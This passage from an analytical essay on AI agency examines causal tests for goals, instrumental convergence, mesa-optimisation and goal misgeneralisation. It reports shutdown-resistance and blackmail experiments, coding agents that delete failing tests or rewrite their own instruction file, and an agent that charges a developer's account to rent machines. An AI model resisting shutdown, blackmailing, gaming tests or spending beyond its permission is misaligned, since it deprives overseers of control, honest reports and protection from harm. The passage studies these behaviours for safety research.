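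Kenton and colleagues then attach a second variable, called a mechanism, to each of these three. It holds the rule by which the first variable depends on its causes. The mechanism for the mouse's position is the slipperiness of the ice, the mechanism for getting cheese is how likely the cheese is to be in each place, and the mechanism for the choice is the mouse's policy. They imagine the mouse playing the game repeatedly and learning only from earlier rounds. A change to a mechanism lasts through every round, so the mouse can find out about it and adjust. A shove in a single round changes the mouse's position only in that round, too late for its policy to respond.

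Going right finds the cheese if the mouse keeps its footing and the cheese is on the right, or if it slips and the cheese is on the left:

$$P(\text{cheese} \mid \text{right}) = pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70$$

Going left finds it the remaining 30% of the time. The table gives the same calculation after various interventions on the mechanisms.

| Chance of moving as chosen | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Right finds it | Left finds it | An informed mouse goes |
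|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | 70% | 30% | Right |
| 75% | 10% | 30% | 70% | Left |
| 25% | 90% | 30% | 70% | Left |
| 25% | 10% | 70% | 30% | Right |
| 50% | 90% | 50% | 50% | Either way |

If the ice is so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the side opposite the one it aims for, it should aim away from the cheese. A creature that always ran toward the cheese would usually miss it, so the third row is a better test than the second.

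The full procedure turns experiments of this kind into a graph with the decisions and goals marked on it.

1. Choose the variables, and find a way to measure and set each one and its mechanism.
2. Hold everything fixed except two items, vary the first and see whether the second responds. If it does, draw an arrow. On the icy grid, this gives arrows to the mouse's policy from both the slipperiness and the cheese's odds.
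3. Find out which of these arrows reflect something the mouse wants for its own sake. Suppose the cheese no longer depends on where the mouse stands. The mouse then stops caring how slippery the floor is, so position was only a means. Nothing in the graph comes after the cheese, so its arrow survives. As a further check, suppose the mouse's choice no longer affects its position. It should now ignore the cheese's odds as well, because no choice can help.
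4. Label a variable as a decision if its mechanism receives a surviving arrow, and as a utility (something an agent is after) if its mechanism sends one.

For the mouse, this test classifies the choice as a decision, the cheese as its goal and the position as neither. An experiment can thus separate final goals from instrumental subgoals, a distinction Bostrom drew in words.

Kenton and colleagues apply the method to an earlier proposal for safer content recommendation. A recommender rewarded for clicks may have reason to push users towards extreme views, since people with extreme views click more predictably. The proposal was to reward it instead for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, and the proposal's diagram suggested that the recommender would then have no reason to change anyone's mind. But engineers commonly build such a user model from past clicks. If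 people began to react differently to what they were shown, the click records would change, and so would the user model and eventually the recommender's policy. The policy adapts to how people's opinions respond, so by this test the system influences those opinions in a goal-directed way. The original diagram couldn't show this because it left out the mechanisms.

The procedure provably recovers the right graph under five assumptions. One is that every agent responds optimally to every intervention, which real systems will probably violate. Another is that no two agents share a goal, so the procedure labels a robot and a person as a single agent if the robot's only aim is to get the person what that person wants. The proof also assumes that each agent's goal stays fixed while the experimenter varies everything else. A system that changed its goal halfway through could therefore produce a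 misleading graph, much as the triangle that switched balloons caused trouble for an observer who ruled out switching.

### The thermostat and its makers

Suppose someone replaces the boiler that a thermostat controls with a cooler. When the room falls below 20 degrees, the thermostat switches the cooler on and keeps it running as the room gets colder. The thermostat alone fails the test. But its designers would have wired it the other way round if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it passes.

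Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and training strengthens the ones that earn reward. Suppose a simulated mouse is trained with the cheese usually on the right, and the cheese is moved to the left after training stops. The mouse still goes right, but if training resumes, it learns to go left. The training process therefore counts as an agent, while the policy it produces, once frozen, in general does not. They present this as a finding about simple agents, which often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

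Roman Leventov, commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Discovering Agents*, objects that most readers think of agents as physical things, and that it is strange to call a thermostat combined with its design history an agent. It is strange, but it helps identify what will respond to a change. Nothing will respond if the boiler in one house becomes a cooler tonight, but a manufacturer will respond if its supplier makes the same substitution across next year's range. The more serious problem with including the makers is that almost any artefact then counts as an agent, even the rock, if a plumber picked it out to block the pipe.

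Tom Everitt, one of the paper's co-authors, accepts that much agency is inherited in this way. In a comment on zac_kenton's forum post *Discovering Agents* (2022), he gives the example of a spinal reflex. Evolution under other conditions would have given people other reflexes, so he treats the reflex as a "decision" that evolution made. He contrasts the reflex with "proper agents", which can adapt without their makers. Humans are proper agents because they can cope with a new environment without evolving again.

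In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues treat this contrast as a matter of degree, based on how fast and how well a system adapts. A person who feels cold puts on a coat, while a species takes many generations to grow thicker fur. The paper borrows Dennett's ranking of creatures, which starts with those that adapt only by evolution, followed by those that learn from experience, those that plan, and those that learn from others. Language models probably belong in the last group, because people can teach them things in a prompt.

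### Models that adapt within a conversation

That possibility makes it hard to say what a frozen policy is. Imagine two simulated mice that can no longer learn, in a grid without ice. One always goes right, while the other looks for the cheese and goes towards it. When the cheese moves to the left, the second mouse goes left. Its policy has changed if "policy" means how the mouse behaves in this grid from now on, but not if it means the complete rule from everything the mouse can see to its next move, because that rule included "go towards the cheese" from the start.

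A language model is like the second mouse. Its weights are a fixed rule for turning text into text, but the input text can say that the cheese has moved. Ryan Carey, another commenter on the forum post, asked what counts as a policy in a physical system and doubted that there was an objectively right answer. Everitt replied that in the repeated game, the policy is whatever rule the player settles into after many rounds. On that reading, a model with fixed weights passes the test if it settles on different choices in the same conversation after the payoffs change. This reading seems better for safety purposes, because the people affected by an agent need to know whether it will find a way around a change, and its weights may stay the same whether or not it does.

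Recent experiments come close to running this test. In one task in *S1CogBench* (2026), models chose repeatedly between options with uncertain rewards, and the better option changed from time to time. In the first five trials after a reversal, a model called Jev picked the new better option 36.7% of the time, and by trials 15 to 19 it did so 85.0% of the time. Two other models improved similarly. Minitaur picked the same option on all 800 trials, and the remaining models picked the new better option only 43% to 55% of the time in trials 15 to 19.

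Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, tested agents that work through the command line. They took tasks that a model could solve, found an assumption behind each solution and broke it without changing the goal. For example, they might make the folder where a solution saves its output read-only. They kept a change only if the original solution failed and another one worked, so an agent that passed the altered task had almost certainly adapted.

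On one of the three sets of tasks, the average success rate of seven models fell from 84.1% to 53.4%. GPT-5.5 fell from 97.0% to 74.5%, and the open model GPT-OSS-120B from 78.6% to 29.4%. (GPT-5.5 may have had an advantage because it also generated the altered tasks, and the researchers kept only those it had solved at least once.) The weaker agents often came across evidence of the change but repeated the approach that had failed, or gave up early. When the instructions disclosed the change but gave no advice on handling it, the models recovered a substantial part of the loss. The disclosed version more closely matches Kenton and colleagues' definition, which concerns an informed agent. The undisclosed version also measures whether an agent can discover the change on its own. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) suggests that an agent might fail to do so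 because language models seldom check the alternatives again once they have found a clear winner.

Success after a change is weaker evidence of adaptation when an agent can hedge, because an agent that always calls every tool will succeed whichever one works. Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, gave agents three interchangeable groups of scheduling tools and silently changed which group worked. After a switch to a group that had never worked before, GPT-5.5 still completed 87% of its turns, but largely because it called the other groups as well. Ye therefore also measured the share of calls that went to the working group, multiplied across successive changes. GPT-5.5 scored 0.14 on this measure, but 0.86 when instructed to reuse whatever had worked last and to switch after a failure. The same instruction raised DeepSeek V4 Pro from 0.38 to 0.74 but barely helped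 two smaller models. How well an agent adapts can therefore depend on its prompt as well as its weights, so a verdict on GPT-5.5 is hard to interpret without knowing the prompt and the harness.

Some agents also continue part of their training while they work. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) compared agents that keep their experience in context with agents that use it to update their own weights. Adding one form of reinforcement learning improved average results under every method of managing context tested. An agent that updates its own weights has no frozen policy to test separately, because training is still changing the policy.

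A system could pass on the icy grid with a table of four rows, one for each combination of ice and cheese, but it would need much more to pass everywhere. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, prove that if an agent does nearly as well as possible under a large enough range of changes to its environment, it must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. The closer its choices are to the best ones, the more accurate the model. Their proof recovers the model by finding the points at which the agent's choice changes.

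In the icy mouse example, suppose the experimenter announces that the cheese will be placed on the left with probability r, and that otherwise the usual odds apply. If q is the usual probability that the cheese is on the right, that probability is now q(1 − r), and the mouse should switch to going left when it falls below one half. If the mouse switches at r = 4/9, then q must be 0.9, so the experimenter can infer the cheese's usual odds from the mouse's choices alone.

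Strictly, the theorem doesn't cover this mouse, because it assumes that the agent's decision does not influence utility through the environment. Richens and Everitt expect that it can be extended. Under their result, an observer could reconstruct the model from the agent's choices, but the agent need not store it as a separate part.

### Does the frame decide the answer?

The verdict on the thermostat depended on whether its designers were included, and the verdict on the second mouse depended on the meaning of "policy". Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that every judgement about agency depends on choices like these. They start from an account by the philosophers Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), which they divide into four conditions: an agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal,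 and adapts its behaviour to reach that goal. A reference frame is a set of decisions about how to judge all four.

The boundary between an agent and its surroundings can depend on the activity. In an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, a stick may count as part of the person wielding it or as part of the surroundings. An observer can use Kenton and colleagues' causal analysis to decide whether something is the source of its action, but the result depends on which variables the observer includes. Identifying goals is a familiar problem because any behaviour fits some goal. A fixed rule from inputs to outputs is adaptive if any change in output counts as adaptation, but not if the rule itself must change.

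The last problem also comes up with real data. Minitaur never changed its choice, but the probability it assigned to that choice ranged from 0.56 to 0.93. An observer who counts shifts in probability as adaptation could reach a different verdict from one who counts only changes in choice.

Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but their examples show only that the answer varies with the frame. Some frames may still be better than others for a given purpose. As with MEG, observers who adopt the same frame will agree. Abel and colleagues treat the selection of frames as an open problem and suggest that usefulness for prediction might settle it. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) similarly defines agents relative to a chosen timescale and way of observing a system, and compares systems only where those choices match.

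One can reply that a frame is no longer arbitrary once it's clear which variables matter to the question being asked. In the thermostat example, the manufacturer is irrelevant to a question about one house tonight but relevant to a question about next year's product range, and the two answers don't conflict.

Kenton and colleagues give a harder case, in which someone draws a blueprint, a factory builds a thermometer from it, and the thermometer reads correctly or it doesn't. In a graph with all three variables, the blueprint is the decision, the correct reading is the goal, and the thermometer is neither. The thermometer becomes a decision if the graph omits the blueprint, and the goal if it omits the reading. Each graph still correctly predicts what would change under the interventions it includes, so someone can use either graph that contains the reading to predict what would happen if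 the temperature scale changed. Kenton and colleagues expect that leaving out detail will usually preserve whether there is any agency at all, though not the number of agents, but they have not proved it.

The reply works less well when the question is what goals a system has, because the investigator doesn't yet know which variables matter, and the goals that worry safety researchers most are the ones nobody thought to list. If the graph omits what an agent really wants, the procedure labels whatever leads to it as the goal instead. Suppose a coding agent gets the tests to pass only because it wants the developer's approval. If the graph doesn't include that approval, passing tests will appear to be the agent's final goal. To expose the mistake, someone has to think of approval, add it to the graph and tell the agent that the developer will never see the results.

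### What a system aims at, and where the aim came from

Even with a complete list of variables, the test shows only what a system aims at. In case B, a coding agent deletes the failing tests. An experimenter could change the test software so that a missing test counts as a failure, and tell the agent. If the agent stops deleting tests and looks for another way to get a clean report, its policy responds to what produces a clean report. If it also does this regardless of whether the program works, it is aiming at a clean report rather than a working program.

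As with MEG, two agents with different histories could give the same results. One may have learned its aim from the automatic grader, while the other got it from a user's prompt saying that only the report matters. If they respond identically to every intervention on the tests and the program, the procedure produces identical graphs for them.

To find out where an agent's aim came from, an investigator has to intervene on its possible sources. Deleting the sentence from the prompt would remove the second agent's aim and leave the first one's intact, and retraining the first agent with a different grader could show whether its aim came from the old one. *Agency from a causal perspective* suggests a related extension for preferences about one's own preferences, in which the mechanisms would have mechanisms of their own, but only sketches it. Deletion and retraining can locate an aim in the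 prompt or the weights without showing who put it there. In case D, where the agent rewrote its own instruction file, deleting the new line would have the same effect whether the agent or the developer had typed it. The investigator would have to check the file's edit history to find out which of them did.

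## Subgoals a system creates for itself

In case A, the developer asked for passing tests and the agent rented computers. Nobody had put that aim into a prompt, and training need not have put it into the weights, because planning alone can produce it. Suppose the full set of tests takes twenty hours on one machine and the agent has nine hours overnight. The agent compares the required result with the predicted one, finds that it will be eleven hours short, and looks for an action that closes the gap. Splitting the tests across three machines would cut the time to about seven hours, so getting two more machines becomes a goal. Renting them takes money, so getting access to the developer's account becomes another. A planner of this kind works backwards, turning each unmet condition into a new subgoal, until it reaches something it can do immediately.

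Most subgoals are welcome. To repair a program, an agent has to find the failing test, read the code and guess at the fault, and a developer who had to list these steps would gain little by delegating. But an agent can add "charge the developer's card" to its plan for the same reason it adds "open the file with the bug", which is that the step serves another goal. The developer would reject the charge for reasons that aren't part of the goal "tests passing by morning", such as the size of the bill. Separating routine subgoals from objectionable ones therefore requires knowing what else the user cares about, as well as reading the plan.

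### Why different goals might share subgoals

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that people can predict some objectionable subgoals without knowing the system's task. One of his examples is a robot built to play chess. If someone switches it off, it wins no more games, so a sufficiently capable robot has a reason to prevent that. It also has a reason to acquire more computers, which would let it search for better moves. It would resist having its goal changed from chess to draughts, for the reason that Bostrom later gave. Omohundro called such tendencies "drives" and expected them to appear unless designers specifically counteracted them.

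Bostrom generalised the claim, arguing that some things would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His list is survival, keeping one's goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Researchers call this idea instrumental convergence. It would let people foresee dangerous behaviour in a system whose final goal they don't know. The reference article *Instrumental convergence* illustrates the same inference with a huge alien machine strung with superconducting cables. We could recognise it as the product of advanced technology without knowing its purpose, because many different purposes would lead a builder to make something like it.

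### Counting outcomes

Alex Turner and colleagues formalized the idea mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). Their theorems concern agents moving between states that carry rewards, but a smaller example shows the principle. Suppose an agent has two actions. The first leads to outcome W, and the second lets the agent choose X, Y or Z. To represent our ignorance of its goals, we draw the values of the four outcomes independently from the same continuous distribution. Each outcome is equally likely to be the best, and the second action makes three of them available, so the agent prefers that action with probability 3/4.

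The shape of the distribution doesn't matter. If any four different values are assigned to the outcomes in all 24 possible orders, the highest value lands on X, Y or Z in 18 of them. Turner and colleagues argue similarly. They shuffle which states receive which rewards in a reward function and show that, in environments with the right symmetries, the optimal policy keeps more options open for most of the shuffled versions. Thorstad (2026) explains in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that "power" in this model means the ability to reach valuable states in the future.

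If shutdown is one outcome and staying on lets an agent choose among 99 others, an agent with randomly drawn values will prefer to stay on 99 times in 100.

This reasoning assumes that, before we learn the agent's values, every outcome is equally likely to be the one it values most. It also assumes that the agent chooses optimally, is still in control when it reaches the second choice, and loses no value by getting there. The table shows results when some of these assumptions are changed, using values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

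| Situation | Chance that the second action is better |
|---|---|
| The agent will pick among X, Y and Z | 75% |
| A random draw will pick among X, Y and Z | 50% |
| The agent will pick, but getting there costs 0.25 | 50% |
| The agent will pick among 99 outcomes, at no cost | 99% |

In the second row, the agent compares W with the average of the other three, which is equally likely to be higher or lower than W, so the whole advantage comes from being able to choose later. In the third row, a cost of a quarter of the full range of values cancels the advantage almost exactly. For a cost c, the chance that W is better is (1 − c⁴)/4 + c, which is 0.499 when c = 0.25.

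Trained systems are rarely optimal, which looks like a serious gap in the result. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli narrowed it in 2022 by extending the result to less-than-optimal ways of deciding, provided that a change in the system's target can redirect its choices towards most of the available outcomes. The assumption about random values is harder to remove, and the developer in case A did not choose a goal at random.

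### Having more options and wanting to survive

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow accepts the random draw for the sake of argument and asks how much follows from it. He first separates two claims that Bostrom's formulation conflates: that resources, technology and so on would be useful to an agent if it had them, and that the agent would be rational to pursue them. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his ends, but he isn't trying to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Predicting what an AI system will do requires the second claim, which doesn't follow from the first.

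Gallow then imagines a superintelligent agent whose desires we know nothing about. He represents its desires as a function that assigns a number to each way the world could turn out, and draws those numbers under three conditions. Every outcome has the same expected value, values above and below that average are equally probable, and how much the agent likes one outcome is independent of how much it likes another. In a single choice between two actions, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either one, regardless of how they affect its survival or wealth.

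With three or more actions, a bias appears, but an unexpected one. If the values follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, our uncertainty about the expected utility of an action has standard deviation

$$\sigma \sqrt{\sum_o p_o^2}$$

where p_o is the probability that the action leads to outcome o. An action with a certain result gives σ. One that leads to any of three results with equal probability gives only 0.58σ, because good and bad values partly cancel out. The more widely spread action is more likely to come out best (and also more likely to come out worst), so the agent leans towards actions that leave less to chance. Gallow sees no reason why this should favour most of the items on Bostrom's list. An agent that improves its own intelligence can't easily foresee what it will do afterwards, so self-improvement may leave more to chance.

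The bias is also limited. With n available actions, each has at least a 1 in 2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being the agent's choice, or 25% when there are three. That bound depends on allowing the agent to have preferences about everything it does, including how it reaches an outcome. A machine whose main goal is to calculate the digits of pi might not want to interrupt its calculations to seize anyone's resources. Gallow notes that Turner and colleagues, among others, describe decisions too coarsely to include such preferences.

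Gallow's result for decisions made in stages agrees with the counting example. If a new prize is offered each day and taking one ends the game, an agent with random desires will very probably wait on the first day. He also finds a bias towards keeping one's present desires in many simple decisions. However, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals.

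But a preference for further choices is different from a preference for staying alive. In one of Gallow's examples, the agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Playing opens up more possible sequences of choices, so an agent with random desires is more likely to play than to take the safe option. The 99-in-100 figure for shutdown therefore depends heavily on describing shutdown as one outcome and every alternative as leaving the agent free to choose.

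Gallow concludes that the thesis contains some truth but gives at best weak support to the prediction that superintelligence leads to catastrophe by default. That seems right for random desires, but a defender of Bostrom can reply that they are the wrong test. People give agents goals such as repairing software, running experiments and making money. Computing time, passwords and an uninterrupted run help with nearly all of these. Convergence among assigned goals could therefore be much stronger than convergence among all goals that can be defined mathematically. It could also be weaker, because assigned goals come with budgets, deadlines and training to follow instructions. Gallow allows that training an agent for a task probably makes it want that task more than some arbitrary alternative. We can't tell from the theorems which effect is larger.

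### How far an agent would go

An agent that pursues resources may still limit how far it goes. Thorstad distinguishes pursuing power at all from pursuing it to a degree that would, if successful, permanently disempower humanity. Money would help with many of his own goals, he writes, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Anyone who argues that AI power-seeking will end in catastrophe has to show that AI systems would care so little about such things that they would accept humanity's ruin to gain power. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar comparison with states, which seek power without always destroying their rivals, perhaps because they give some weight to the welfare of the people in rival states. They consider the exact force of convergence arguments an open question.

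Supporters usually fill this gap by arguing that it is hard to give a system the right goals. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, imagined a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone alive tumours so that it can test more drugs. Thorstad answers that this danger comes from machines that take simple instructions literally. He put the plan to GPT-4o, already an old model at the time, and it refused for the obvious moral reasons.

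This is weak evidence about what a model would do as an agent. The coding agents that knowingly cheated on the impossible sorting task show that a model can recognise an objection and still ignore it. But Thorstad's broader point still holds. Whether an agent takes a useful but forbidden step depends on how much weight it gives to considerations other than its task, and a theorem about the usefulness of resources doesn't determine that weight.

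### Is the concept too vague?

A harsher criticism came in October 2026, when *Instrumental convergence is incoherent* (Arepo, 2026) argued that researchers have used the term so loosely that it may never have produced a meaningful prediction. Arepo suspects that no definition can repair it, and even on the best reading he can find, he considers it a poor guide to how AI systems behave. He also objects to using it to explain that summer's attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He wants a framework based more closely on evidence.

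The charge of vagueness applies more to Bostrom's wording than to the later work. He refers to "a wide range" of goals and situations without stating its limits, so seeing one agent ignore or acquire resources does little to test the claim. Sharadin adds in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that the argument needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. The answer can depend on which alternative is used for comparison. For example, renting machines makes passing tests more likely than doing nothing would, but perhaps no more likely than phoning the developer would.

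Still, the reference article's definition is usable. An agent's instrumental strategy is the policy it selects because it expects that policy to bring about its goal, and convergence means that very different goals lead to very similar strategies. Once the goals, the situation and the available actions are specified, one can calculate how often a given strategy comes out best. The counting example is one such calculation, and Gallow's, which reaches a largely negative answer, is another. The concept is coherent, since it can be used in a calculation that gives a negative answer. But it explains little on its own, so anyone who uses it to explain an incident should state which alternatives the agent had and why the chosen strategy served its goal better.

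### When a means looks like an end

An observer who sees an agent pursuing something still has to find out whether it wants that thing for its own sake. A theorem about MEG, the measure that scores how much better a goal predicts behaviour than random guessing does, shows why this can be difficult. Let D stand for a system's decisions, T for a target and S for a set of intermediate variables. Suppose that S separates D from T, which means that once S is known, the decisions carry no further information about the target. MacDermott and colleagues prove that

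$$\text{MEG}_T(D) \le \text{MEG}_S(D)$$

The system then looks at least as strongly directed at the intermediate variables as at the target. The paper calls this a result about "pseudo-terminal goals" ("terminal goal" is another name for a final goal).

This holds because any utility function over the target can be converted into one over S by giving each value of S the average utility that follows from it. Every policy has the same average utility under both functions, so they predict the same behaviour and get the same score. The search over all utility functions of S includes the new one and may find another that scores higher.

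To meet the condition, it is not enough for the decision to affect the target only through S. In the corridor, the mouse's move affects whether it gets the cheese only through where the mouse ends up, yet a mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69 for the cheese and zero for position. It goes left half the time and right half the time, so no fixed preference for one end of the corridor predicts its moves. Position does not separate the decision from the target because the cheese's location influences both. If S includes the locations of both the mouse and the cheese, the condition holds and the score for S is 0.69.

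For MacDermott and colleagues, the theorem is useful because observers need not follow an agent into the distant future. Under these conditions, an agent directed at something next week will also appear directed at something tomorrow. The same fact can lead observers to mistake a subgoal for the agent's final goal. The coding agent described earlier, for example, tries to pass tests only to win the developer's approval. If approval depends only on the test report, the agent scores at least as high for the report as for approval. Adding approval to the list of variables therefore does not reveal the mistake unless the experimenter also breaks the link between the report and approval, as in the adaptation test.

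The rented machines in case A don't meet the condition. The agent's repairs to the program also affect whether the tests pass, so the number of machines it rented doesn't capture much of its influence on the result. The theorem gives no reason to expect a high score for machines, and a low score would not show that renting them was harmless.

### Tests on language models

Experiments on language models give mixed evidence of instrumental behaviour. In a harmless example from the maze study by Arghal and colleagues, a model fetched keys for locked doors, which is ordinary planning, but it also picked up useless keys. The second behaviour suggests that an apparent subgoal can be just a habit.

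*Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025) tested directly for one of Omohundro's drives. Models worked through simple problems on a computer and learned partway through that it would shut down before they could finish. They had enough access to disable the shutdown mechanism. Several leading models of the time, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes did so even when instructed not to interfere. In some versions of the test, the rate reached 97%.

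The rate depended strongly on how clearly the prompt instructed the model to allow shutdown and how far it suggested that the model's own survival was at stake. Surprisingly, models obeyed the instruction less often when it appeared in the system prompt than when it came from the user. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind (2025) examined an earlier version of the test and suspected that the models faced conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to permit shutdown. When the researchers told the model that permitting shutdown took priority, Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped resisting. This suggests that the model was treating shutdown as an obstacle to its task, which is close to what Omohundro predicted. It also means that a clear instruction can remove the behaviour in at least some cases.

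*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025) gave 16 models control of email at a fictional company. From the messages, a model learned that an executive was about to replace it with another system and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict between the model's goal and the company's, harmful behaviour nearly disappeared. Explicit prohibitions reduced blackmail considerably but did not eliminate it.

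These percentages do not estimate how often deployed agents blackmail people, because the researchers deliberately closed off most other ways for the models to achieve their goals, and the models may have recognized that they were being tested. In a variant where Claude Opus 4 had to state whether it thought the situation was real, it blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was being tested.

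In another variant, which bears more directly on instrumental reasoning, the researchers told the models that the replacement would pursue the same goal, and some still resorted to blackmail. If survival were only a means to the assigned goal, the models would have no reason to resist an equally capable successor with that goal, so a purely instrumental explanation doesn't fit well. The models may have misjudged the successor, copied the behaviour of threatened machines in fiction, or acquired some tendency towards self-preservation in training. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

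In Zhou and Ackerman's writing competitions, by contrast, models made no detectable extra effort to win funding for outcomes they preferred. This may be because the shutdown and blackmail tests threatened an assigned task or the agent itself, while the competitions offered to satisfy a preference the model had expressed only by choosing between options. These results are all compatible with models that plan well for their current task and much less consistently for anything else.

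### Did the agent in case A choose a goal?

The agent in case A chose to get more machines when it could have run only the most important tests, made the tests faster or left the developer a message. But this was a choice of means, which can be checked by changing the circumstances. If the tests took one hour, or the developer had already reserved enough machines, an agent that rents machines only to run the tests would not rent any. If it kept renting them, that would count against the instrumental explanation.

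Counting case A as goal choice would make the category very broad. It would include, for example, a navigation program that adds a charging stop the driver didn't mention to a long journey. It seems better to reserve "choosing its own goals" for changes in what a system ultimately pursues, and to say that the agent in case A chose its own subgoal. But an agent that is faithful to its assigned task can still run up a large bill, and correcting its final goal won't help, because that goal is already the one the developer gave it. A spending limit would help, as would a rule that the agent must ask before paying for anything.

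## Goals that nobody assigned

In case A, the agent came up with only the means. In case B, the agent's preference for clean test reports came from training, and in case E it is unclear where the idea of a website came from. Behaviour alone doesn't show where a goal came from, so definitions based on origin must also consider the goal's history. Training may have encoded the goal in the weights, or engineers may have built the system to generate goals. Some philosophers also ask whether a system could have purposes of its own, as living things do.

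### Objectives that training finds

Training searches for weights that score well on some measure, such as reward in a game. In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues ask what follows if this search finds a model that itself searches. They define an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score highly on an objective explicitly represented inside it. A network that plans a route by internally comparing the lengths of several candidates would qualify. A bottle cap keeps water in well but isn't an optimiser, because its designers did the searching.

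Hubinger and colleagues call a trained network that scores its own options against an objective a mesa-optimiser. The base objective is what the training process uses to score the model, and the mesa-objective is what the model uses to score its options. The two can differ because training scores only the model's behaviour, so it can leave in place any internal objective that produces good behaviour in the training situations. They compare this to evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants. People ended up caring about food, company and sex, and many use contraception. A learned objective could also concern events after the training episode ends, which matters for some threat models.

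Researchers call it an outer alignment failure when the base objective doesn't capture what the designers want, and an inner alignment failure when the base objective is right but the model learns a different one.

The definition is strict, however, and a model could fail to meet it while still pursuing the wrong thing very competently. The Qwen coding model seemed to work out its current goal at each step by rereading the prompt, and it is unclear whether that counts as an explicitly represented objective. No one has a reliable way to find such an objective in a large network.

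### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, defines goal misgeneralisation through behaviour. A policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward in a new situation but the "agent" explanation of Orseau and colleagues still fits it better than their "device" explanation. The second condition excludes systems that simply break down in unfamiliar situations.

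Their best-known experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In every training level, the coin lay at the far right. After training, the researchers moved it to random places. The agent still handled the obstacles skilfully, but it usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. Getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end had earned the same reward throughout training, so training had not favoured the intended goal over the other.

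When the researchers placed the coin at random in just a few per cent of the training levels, the agent missed it much less often. In another game, they rewarded an agent for opening chests in levels where keys were scarce. In levels with many keys and few chests, it kept collecting keys it couldn't use, much as GPT-OSS-20B later did in its text mazes.

The networks were small, but the experiment shows that a correct reward does not guarantee the intended goal. Case B may instead be an example of what Anthropic calls specification gaming, in which a model satisfies the letter of its training but not the spirit. If the coding agent deleted tests during training and the grader rewarded it for doing so, the grader was at fault, and the agent learned to do what was rewarded. If every training project had protected its test files, however, the agent would have needed a working program to get a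 clean report. It could have gotten a clean report without one only on the developer's machine, and deleting the tests there would be goal misgeneralisation. Engineers would fix specification gaming by repairing the grader and goal misgeneralisation by varying the training projects, but the missing tests alone don't show which problem they have.

### Consistent preferences in language models

In a game, researchers can list a few candidate goals and test them. Language models have a far wider range of possible aims. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, therefore looked for goals in the pattern of a model's choices. They wrote descriptions of several hundred outcomes, including sums of money, policies and lives saved, and repeatedly asked models which of two outcomes they preferred. They then fitted a utility function in which each outcome x has an average value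 μₓ and some noise σₓ. The probability that a model prefers x to y is

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where Φ converts the gap between the averages, measured in units of noise, into a probability. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of one unit gives 84%.

A utility function cannot fit a model's preferences exactly if the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, because no assignment of numbers can reproduce that cycle. Mazeika and colleagues found that as models became more capable, such cycles became rarer, falling below 1% in the largest models, and the fitted functions predicted the models' choices better. More capable models also tended to assign lower utility to outcomes in which their own values would later change.

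Some of the fitted values were disturbing. GPT-4o appeared willing to trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Probably no one at OpenAI intended this, so if the model really has that preference, it is a goal that nobody assigned.

But a ratio of ten to one can come from a moderate bias towards one country in a model that barely responds to the number of people saved. The researchers calculated such ratios by fitting curves in which value rises with the logarithm of that number. Suppose, with invented figures, that saving N people is worth 0.3 × ln N, plus a bonus of 0.7 if they live in country J. Saving ten people elsewhere is then worth 0.69, about the same as saving one person in J, so the ratio is about ten to one. With one unit of noise, this model chooses J over another country 76% of the time when the numbers are equal, and it chooses ten lives over one in the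 same country only about 76% of the time.

The format of the questions also affects the results. A model that regards all lives as equal can't express this when it must choose one of two options. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question in both orders so that a habit of choosing the first option would show up as indifference, but this doesn't remove every effect of wording. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2025) showed in *Randomness, Not Representation* that small changes in format can greatly alter the values models express in surveys.

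It is also unclear whether consistent answers amount to goals, because the models in Zhou and Ackerman's study chose consistently but made no detectable extra effort for the outcomes they preferred.

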